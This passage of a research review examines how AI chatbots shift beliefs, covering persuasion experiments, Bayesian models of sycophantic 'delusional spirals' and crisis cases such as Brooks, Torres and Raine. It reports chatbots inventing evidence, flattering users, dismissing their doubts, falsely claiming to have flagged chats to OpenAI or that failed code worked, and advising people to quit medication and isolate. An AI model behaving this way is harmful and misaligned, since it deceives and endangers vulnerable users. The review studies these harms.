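| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Requiring the AI to be accurate more than halved its ability to promote a theory but had little effect on its ability to debunk one. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so an accurate AI could make less of a case for them. In about 15% of conversations, it made no attempt to promote the theory and often argued against it, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

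Even when its claims were accurate, the AI could still mislead people by selecting facts that suggested a wrong conclusion and leaving out the context. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. A sycophantic chatbot could likewise strengthen a user's mistaken belief without lying, by mentioning what supports the belief more often than what doesn't.

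GPT-5.2, the fourth newer model, mostly refused to promote the theories. When it was supposed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Its developer's safeguards evidently made a difference. The other three models usually complied and freely invented evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, more than 80% of the claims in favour of a theory were false.

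### Correction and sharing

After the final questions, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to a new AI, which identified and rebutted the false claims in their first conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% confidence in the second experiment finished at 10%.

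These corrections came within minutes, from the researchers who had carried out the deception and were now admitting it. A user who has spent months developing a belief with a chatbot may be harder to persuade, particularly if the person correcting them is a relative whom the chatbot has led them to distrust. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting belief, about twice the drop among those who heard the case for it and then the correction. The correction addressed only specific false claims, which may explain the difference.

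In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points.

Promoting the theory had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each increased the proportion of participants willing to share a supportive post by almost nine percentage points, and even these increases could be due to chance. Yet both models had raised belief in the theory by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that may be false because it could damage their reputation.

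This result conflicts with the pattern in voting and political action, where AI mainly mobilized people who already agreed with it. But these participants were undecided, and people may need to be fairly sure of a conspiracy theory before they will defend it in public. Writing an imaginary post is also very different from acting on a belief in private, where people may have no reputation to protect.

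### How direct the comparison is

Costello and colleagues come closest to directly comparing support with opposition. They randomly assigned participants to a supporting or an opposing AI, so the two groups and their theories were similar. They measured both effects on the same scale, and participants started near its middle, which limits ceiling effects.

These experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, because such groups had barely changed their beliefs in earlier experiments. But the two effects are so similar that a small drift in belief could change which is larger. If belief would have risen by 0.75 points without persuasion, the two effects in the first experiment would be equal, at about 12.9 points each.

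A bigger limitation is that undecided people had no firm belief to protect or strengthen. The predictions from motivated resistance and confirmation bias concern beliefs people already hold, but the researchers excluded anyone who rated their theory at 75 or above. The undecided participants also had different leanings. An AI arguing for a theory supported the leaning of someone who started at 70 and opposed that of someone who started at 30, and the averages combine the two.

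Although participants chose the theory, the researchers decided which side the AI would argue. They instructed it to make the most compelling case it could and to persist if the participant changed the subject. A sycophantic chatbot would more often follow the user's lead, which might make it less influential with someone who starts to have doubts and more influential with someone who keeps asking for reassurance. The conversations were also short, with a median of about five minutes in the first three experiments and ten in the fourth, which left little time for participants and the AI to keep building on each other's claims.

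## Mathematical models of a chatbot that agrees

Most experiments with agreeing chatbots last minutes, but a delusional spiral can run through hundreds of conversations, and researchers cannot ethically try to cause one. They can instead calculate what would happen to an imaginary user who follows fixed rules through a long conversation. This can show whether agreement alone could make even someone with no confirmation bias certain of a false belief, though not how often real users spiral.

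### One round of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who asks a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations, "safe" is the true answer and the user starts out 50% confident of each. Every round has four steps:

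1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, which we can think of as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot tells the user one fact. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
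4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's theorem, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

A fact pointing to "dangerous" has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so seeing one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. A fact pointing to "safe" divides those odds by 1.5.

Unlike the AI in a persuasion experiment, the chatbot has no position of its own. It will support "dangerous" in one round and "safe" in the next if the user changes her mind. The risk is a feedback loop in which each agreeable reply makes the user a little more certain, and so more likely to state the same opinion again and get more support for it.

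### How often users become certain of something false

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer.

With an impartial chatbot, this happened only when chance produced a long run of misleading facts. Under the model's rules, the probability was at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was clearly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was, it reached 50%, and the other half of users became just as confident of the truth. A chatbot that always agrees gives the user no information about the world, so the outcome depends on which opinion the user happens to voice in the early rounds.

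We can see how the feedback takes over by writing *p* for the user's confidence in the false answer and *π* for the share of sycophantic replies. The next reply supports the false answer with probability

*πp* + (1 − *π*) × 2/5.

If half the replies are sycophantic, a user who is more than 60% confident of the false answer is more likely to hear support for it than contradiction. Under the same rules, about 30% of users would end up in a catastrophic spiral.

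Chandra and colleagues suggest that between 50% and 70% of real chatbot replies are sycophantic, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues (2025). But those tests used medical and mathematical questions, and according to Batista and Griffiths, the models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The share of replies that would count as sycophantic in the simulation could therefore be much lower.

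Invented facts can mislead people even without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate of invention. The random chatbot's errors don't depend on what the user has just said, so they don't create a feedback loop.

### How many messages it takes

The multiplier of 1.5 lets us work out how many messages a user would need to become 99% confident. The number is

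*n* = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(multiplier),

rounded up. It counts net messages, meaning supporting messages minus opposing ones. The table applies the formula to three invented users. The last one resists the messages, which cuts the multiplier to 1.2.

| Invented user | Starting belief | Multiplier | Net messages to reach 99% | Belief after 12 net messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 1.5 | 12 | 99% |
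| Doubter who doesn't resist | 10% | 1.5 | 17 | 94% |
| Doubter who resists | 10% | 1.2 | 38 | 50% |

Starting from doubt adds only five messages, while resistance adds another 21. Even so, the resistant doubter gains 40 percentage points from the first 12 messages, close to the undecided user's 49. Both would be enormous effects in a persuasion experiment, but the user who started undecided is now nearly certain, while the doubter is now undecided.

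In Chandra and colleagues' model, the doubter would hardly ever receive those 17 messages. At 10% confidence she voices the false belief in only one round in ten, and in the other nine a sycophantic chatbot pushes her towards the truth. Even if it agreed with her every time, she would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming 99% confident of the false answer. To convert a doubter, an AI has to keep arguing for one side, as in the persuasion experiments. The exception would be a user who keeps bringing up an idea because it is exciting, although she thinks it is probably wrong. The model excludes this case because it assumes that what people say depends on what they believe.

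The exact counts mean little, because Chandra and colleagues chose the multiplier arbitrarily. If each message tripled the odds, an undecided user would need only five messages. But the arithmetic suggests why short experiments might miss spirals. If each message multiplies the odds by 1.5, the eight rounds that Cheng and colleagues used would bring an undecided user to at most 96% confidence.

### A truthful chatbot and a forewarned user

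Stopping chatbots from making things up, an obvious remedy, reduced spirals but did not eliminate them when Chandra and colleagues simulated it. Their chatbot could report only true facts but still chose the one that best supported the user. Even when only one in ten of its replies was sycophantic, spirals were clearly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

When the user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random. If every reply is selective, a user who is more than about 71% confident of the false answer is more likely to get a fact that supports it than one that contradicts it. Under the model's rules, about 15% of users would spiral, compared with 50% when the chatbot can also lie.

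The truthful chatbot in the simulation is severely limited because it has only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find support for the false opinion more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot has far more than ten facts on almost any subject, so restricting it to the truth might help less than the simulation suggests.

Another remedy is to warn people that a chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues model a forewarned user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then estimates the rate from the replies while also working out whether vaccines are safe.

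The warning helped a great deal. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the scale on the graphs for forewarned users only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unsuspecting users. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, forewarned users still spiraled more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant agreement is easy to spot. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is useful often enough to deserve some trust, but it sometimes misleads users who trust it.

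When the two remedies were combined, forewarned users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to recognize as flattery. Users who worked out that the chatbot was highly sycophantic mostly ignored it and stayed near 50%, so they avoided the false belief but didn't learn the true one.

### Certainty without a change in the average

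Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about averages. Their user has seen some initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, choosing it with the probability she gives it. The chatbot responds with an example, *d*₁, drawn from those that would be typical if *h*\* were true. She mistakes this for new evidence about the world and updates her beliefs. If we average over everything she might say and every example she might get, her new belief in *h* is

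Σ<sub>*d*₁</sub> [ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ Σ<sub>*h*′</sub> *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀) ] × Σ<sub>*h*\*</sub> *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀).

The part in square brackets is Bayes's theorem. The sum after it is the chance that the chatbot produces *d*₁. This sum equals the denominator inside the brackets, because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypotheses. The two cancel and leave

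Σ<sub>*d*₁</sub> *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀),

which is the belief she started with.

Suppose that 100 users are each 60% confident of a claim, and that facts point to the right answer three times out of five, as in Chandra and colleagues' model. On average, 60 users say the claim is true and 40 say it is false. The chatbot gives a fact supporting the claim to 36 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, or 52 in all. Those 52 users become about 69% confident, the other 48 fall to 50%, and the average stays at 60%.

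If the conversations continue, about 60 users become nearly certain that the claim is true and about 40 become nearly certain that it is false. Average confidence in the claim stays at 60% throughout. These results are the same whether the claim is true or false.

Persuasion researchers can measure the average shift towards one side because their AI pushes everyone towards the same stance. This chatbot agrees with everybody, so it pushes people in different directions, and the average would show no influence. Researchers need to measure whether each person moves further in the direction they already leaned.

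Conlon and Schwardmann reported results separately for people who had initially leaned up and people who had leaned down. Talking to a standard chatbot lowered choices by 0.113 standard deviations among those who had leaned up and raised them by 0.103 among those who had leaned down. If the two groups were the same size, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.005 standard deviations. The chatbot brought the groups closer together, but the average would also have barely changed if the chatbot had pushed them apart by similar amounts.

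The cancellation is exact only if the chatbot picks typical examples. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot picks the most supportive fact it can, which would raise the average in the example from 60% to 61.5% after one round. Agreement can therefore shift average opinion somewhat when most people already lean the same way.

### A test with number triples

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the rule was "three even numbers". Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another triple, and they guessed and rated again. They gave their final answer after one more triple from GPT-5.1.

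The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose triples in different ways. If someone guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one might offer 2, 8, 14. Both triples fit the real rule.

| Triples the chatbot offered | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
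| Triples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the default chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0) is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison.

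The evidence that contradiction helps people find the rule is weaker. The difference between confirming and disconfirming triples was 5.7 points and could easily be chance (*p* = .143). People using the default chatbot did 8.2 points worse than those using the disconfirming one, but this was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will do worse. The ordinary 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

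Random triples may have worked better than deliberately disconfirming ones because they can rule out several wrong guesses at once. The triple 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "even numbers in increasing order". A random triple such as 14, 2, 8 refutes both.

The effects on confidence were much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, confirming triples raised confidence by 10.5 points and disconfirming ones lowered it by 15.8. As the theory predicts, people became surer of a wrong answer after seeing examples chosen to fit it. But most of the difference between these two groups came from disconfirming triples lowering confidence. The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking about its guess without seeing new triples.

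Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. Their statistical test was lenient, since it allowed a difference in discovery rates of up to 11.9 points, about twice the default chatbot's rate. They also tested a chatbot told to praise people but given no instructions about which triples to choose, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. This is no lower than with the default chatbot, so the choice of triples may matter more than flattery.

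In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People baffled by the random triples may have been the most likely to quit, which would inflate that group's success rate. But if we count all of these dropouts as failures, the rate is still roughly 25%. If their confidence had not changed, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

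The stakes were low, and participants had no long-held beliefs about number triples. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly that mechanism affects beliefs people care about.

### What the models leave out

The users in these models have no motive to believe anything, so they give opposing facts the same weight as supporting ones, which real believers often don't. Suppose a believer multiplies the odds of a false claim by 1.5 for each supporting fact, but divides them by only 1.2 for each opposing fact. Three in five of an impartial chatbot's facts would oppose the claim, but the facts would still make the believer more confident on average, because 0.4 × ln 1.5 is greater than 0.6 × ln 1.2. Motivated reasoning could therefore produce a spiral without sycophancy.

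The models also treat every message as new evidence. In the crisis conversations, the chatbot often restated what the user had said, so twelve supporting messages might contain only three or four separate reasons. A rational user should count each reason only once, though real people may respond to the repetition anyway.

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult. If she got half her facts from an impartial source and half from a chatbot that always agreed, her risk would be the same as with a chatbot that was sycophantic half the time. By the model's figures, her risk would fall from 50% to about 30%. It would rise again if she withdrew from other people, which Chandra and colleagues acknowledge their model doesn't cover.

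Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence and the user's liking for flattery. In the simplest version of their model, a user without a chatbot has no bias towards either side, and her belief changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H* − *E*.

*H* is the log-odds of the delusional belief, and *E* is the strength of the evidence against it. The number *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The term with *r* represents the user's natural tendency to drift back towards uncertainty. The function sinh *H* is close to *H* for weak beliefs but grows much faster for strong ones, which stops confidence from rising without limit.

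Without outside evidence, the user drifts back to uncertainty if *a* is less than 2*r*. If *a* is greater, even a slight leaning grows until it settles at a high level. For example, with *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, she ends up about 90% confident. As the evidence against her belief (*E*) then increases from zero to 0.9, her confidence falls only to about 79%, but slightly stronger evidence makes the belief collapse. If the model is right, friends could argue with someone for a long time and see little change, yet be close to changing their mind.

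Because *a* is a product, a user who doesn't care for flattery is safe from even the most sycophantic chatbot. This follows from how Ghosh and colleagues wrote their equation, which they didn't test on people. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user has no taste for flattery but still spirals into delusion because she takes the chatbot's facts at face value. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, outside evidence also reaches the user through sources the chatbot cites, and these strengthen the delusion if the chatbot selects ones that agree with her.

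None of these models uses data from people who spiralled, unlike the statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to chat logs. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless argue that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is doubtful, because their unsuspecting user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Someone who pays little attention to what chatbots say is less vulnerable to a sycophantic one, despite being a worse reasoner in many respects.

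Real people can also be harder to mislead than the models imply. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. One explanation they offer is that people have often already thought of the reasons for their own side, so an opposing reason is more likely to be new to them. The models instead give every fact the same weight. Extra sycophancy weakened the shift away from initial leanings, as the models would predict, but the conversations lasted only about three minutes, too short to show whether people would spiral over a hundred rounds.

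## Crisis cases in news reports, court filings and clinical records

The mathematical models describe imaginary users, while records of real crises come from reporters, lawyers, companies and doctors, who wrote them for different reasons. A reporter who has read a whole chat log can establish what the user and the chatbot typed. A legal complaint shows only what one side alleges, and a doctor's note may contain little more than what a patient said about a chatbot.

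### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. The newspaper's investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, makes his case one of the best documented. Over 21 days in May 2025, Brooks spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, typing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

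Brooks had no delusion when he first asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after watching a video about the number with his eight-year-old son. The discussion turned to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and later called his vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary".

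ChatGPT supplied most of the story that grew from Brooks's hunch. It named the new theory and listed uses for it in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, it wrote programs to break the encryption that protects global payments. The programs made little headway, but ChatGPT claimed they had succeeded. This implied that the world's computer security was in danger, and ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people. He sent messages it had drafted to security professionals and government agencies, and hardly anyone answered. The silence should have lowered his confidence, but ChatGPT presented it as a reason to believe, saying that his findings were too serious for people to reply to and that a national security agency was probably watching him.

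Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. On the first night, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy". ChatGPT therefore both supported his idea and repeatedly opposed his doubts.

ChatGPT also falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found this in the logs, as Nolan (2025) reports in *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article for Fortune's Chinese edition.

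The people around Brooks did little to challenge him. His best friend told him he might be onto something, and other friends were excited as well as worried. The only person who replied to his warnings, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof. The friends were reacting to screenshots and images the chatbot had produced, so their encouragement wasn't independent of the chatbot's.

The experts' silence puzzled Brooks, and he asked ChatGPT again whether the whole thing was a hallucination. It said the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it said the discovery wasn't real.

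Gemini was probably more sceptical than ChatGPT because Brooks gave it the finished story in a single message, without the conversation that had built it up. It doesn't seem to have been more sceptical in general. When the reporters gave versions of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the long conversation, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that a second opinion helps mainly when the chatbot giving it hasn't seen the earlier conversation.

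According to Michigan Public (2026), another user, James, also needed outside information to stop believing that he had to rescue his chatbot. He recognized what had happened to him when he read about Brooks.

The logs show what ChatGPT told Brooks, but not whether he would have become unwell without it. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of them, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also considered his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, significant, but she still thought ChatGPT had turned a small spark into "a full-blown fire". Brooks replied that he had smoked cannabis for decades without trouble, and he had no history of mental illness. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right about mania, the sleepless hours on ChatGPT may have been a symptom of it as well as a cause.

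ChatGPT also repeatedly reassured Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, when she expressed doubts. She worried that her seizure medicine was affecting her speech, and Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking it. The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern to the chatbot, which explained her symptoms by telling her that her brain was adjusting. She died in February 2026, and the coroner attributed her death to epilepsy. Her parents are suing OpenAI, which called the case heartbreaking and said that its newer models recognize emergencies better. Wan was not delusional in the way Brooks seemed to be, so a chatbot may be able to overcome a user's doubts even when the user has no mental illness.

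### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he brought up the theory that we live in a computer simulation, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The online forum thread *AI: The psychodramas and the traumas* quotes ChatGPT's reply that he had touched on many people's "private, unshakable intuitions".

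Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He asked ChatGPT how to do this and told it which drugs he was taking. According to an extract published by Longreads (2025), ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with people. He followed the advice and cut ties with friends and family.

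Torres brought the theory and asked for a way out, and the chatbot told him how to find one. Its influence on his actions is easier to see than its influence on his belief, because the instructions were specific and he soon carried them out. Following them may also have affected the belief, since changing his drugs could have made his thinking less clear and avoiding people cut him off from those most likely to object. A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by changing how the user lives, as well as through what it says about the delusion.

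The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to the claim that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. He accepts that its answers fed Torres's paranoia and delusions but sees no evidence that it caused them. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, but that is their own account, and he was already taking ketamine and medication for anxiety. Gruber is right that we can't tell from the logs where Torres's vulnerability came from. His objection is weaker for ChatGPT's advice about medication and friends, which Torres followed.

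### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the first suit of its kind against the company.

The parents say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started discussing suicidal thoughts with it. They allege it encouraged him, gave him detailed instructions and isolated him from people who loved him. They also accuse OpenAI of putting profit ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents of known dangers.

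OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that a change in his medication had made them worse, and that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in exactly the way its makers had programmed it to behave.

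Much of both accounts could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give harmful help in between, and the count doesn't show what followed each recommendation. Both accounts say Adam brought up suicide, but his earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT made him more likely to act on them.

The dispute over his isolation matters for judging how much ChatGPT influenced him. If people had already ignored him, as OpenAI says he reported, the chatbot may have replaced little human help. If it drew him away from a family that would have helped, as his parents allege, its influence could have been large even if he already wanted to die. The full logs might help settle the dispute, but they are under seal.

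No court had decided the question by October 2026. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other suits, including one by Brooks, and paused every case until a single judge took charge. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam's father opposed it. In July, lawyers told that court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 14 October, eight US states each sued OpenAI in their own courts, partly over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide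 and delusions, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### A complaint that the chatbot chose the direction

One of the private suits filed that day alleges instead that the chatbot introduced the beliefs. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to his parents' account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he decided in January to read the *Meditations* of the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. They say that over the next three months the chatbot steered him from Stoicism to Nietzsche and nihilism. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the lawyers claim it did so "unprompted" and convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom.

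If the allegation is correct, this was closer to persuasion than to sycophancy, because Mathias had brought a question about philosophy and no wish to die. His parents also say that he had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. But "unprompted" is the lawyers' description. Many readers move from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche without an AI, and Mathias's follow-up questions could have taken the conversation there. His parents say that by late March he was himself asking ChatGPT about ending his life. To test the claim, someone would have to read the logs in order and note who first raised each idea.

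Whether a complaint traces a delusion to the user or to the chatbot can depend on who is suing. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both estates sued over ChatGPT's role. In the complaints, quoted by Courthouse News, his mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" Soelberg offered, which makes him the source of the delusion, while his own estate alleges that ChatGPT "created and expanded on" a delusional world that he was more than ready to believe. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the second suit continue alongside the first in April 2026. He did not rule on which version is true.

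### What doctors have recorded

Clinicians can supply information that chat logs lack, such as a diagnosis, a medical history and the course of an illness after treatment. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she was taking prescription stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had gone without sleep.

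The woman introduced the idea herself by asking the chatbot to help her find a digital version of her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and later reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Her delusions cleared in hospital with antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and resumed the stimulants while still using chatbots heavily.

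To test whether a drug causes a symptom, doctors check whether the symptom disappears when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. This woman's relapse can't serve as such a test because her medication, stimulants and chatbot use could each have contributed. Unlike Brooks's case, where the diagnosis is disputed, hers does show that a chatbot's encouragement can accompany a first episode of psychosis that doctors have confirmed.

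Olsen and colleagues searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for notes that mentioned chatbots. They read the notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

This search has an advantage over news reports because the researchers chose the clinics in advance rather than starting from a famous case. But psychiatrists weren't told to ask about chatbots, so the notes probably leave out many patients who used them. The 38 may also include people whose illness led them to use the chatbot, or would have taken the same course without it. And since all the patients were already receiving psychiatric care, we can't use the search to estimate how often people without a known illness develop one.

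### Cases known because of the harm

Nearly every case here came to light because something had gone wrong. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the Brooks case because it harmed someone's health, according to the entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). A man who shared the same idea about a four-dimensional universe, was told it was insightful and came to no harm would not appear in the database, a newspaper or a lawsuit. Neither would someone whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide.

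Researchers call this selection on the outcome. It means that a feature can appear in almost every known case and still have nothing to do with the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have long conversations with chatbots, and that 95% of the chatbots affirm whatever the user says:

| Invented group | Users | Crises | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms the user | 950,000 | 95 | 1 in 10,000 |
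| Chatbot doesn't | 50,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose that 100 of a million chatbot users have a crisis, and that 95 of those 100 used an affirming chatbot. If 95% of all the users had affirming chatbots, affirmation made no difference to the risk. If only half did, the risk was 19 times as high for them as for the other users. We can't tell from the crisis cases alone which situation we are in, because we also need to know how many of the users who came to no harm had affirming chatbots.

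Even a complete list of users wouldn't show what would have happened to each without the chatbot. If 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, 100 million chatbot users will include 10,000 who die by suicide that year even if chatbots have no effect. Many of them will have discussed their feelings with a chatbot shortly before, because they used one for many things.

The cases are still useful because they show that chatbots can encourage delusions over weeks, give dangerous advice and dismiss a user's doubts. No survey that reports only averages would have revealed this.

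### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These numbers are far larger than the two dozen lawsuits of July 2026, but dividing the number of lawsuits by them would not measure the risk. The number of lawsuits depends on whether families find the chats and then find a lawyer who expects to win. OpenAI's figures include people who show signs of a crisis, whatever the cause, so they count both users whose psychosis began years before ChatGPT existed and users whose delusions started while using it. People in distress may also be especially likely to turn to a chatbot.

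The Danish figure, 38 out of 54,000 patients, is also 0.07%, but its match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence and not evidence that either is accurate. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot may have harmed them over almost three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who seem unwell in one week.

To find a causal rate, we would need to know what share of the same people would have shown these signs without ChatGPT. If that share were also 0.07%, ChatGPT would have caused no net increase in apparent psychosis or mania. If it were 0.05%, ChatGPT would account for 0.02 percentage points, or about 160,000 people in a week. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with both, and with ChatGPT reducing the total.

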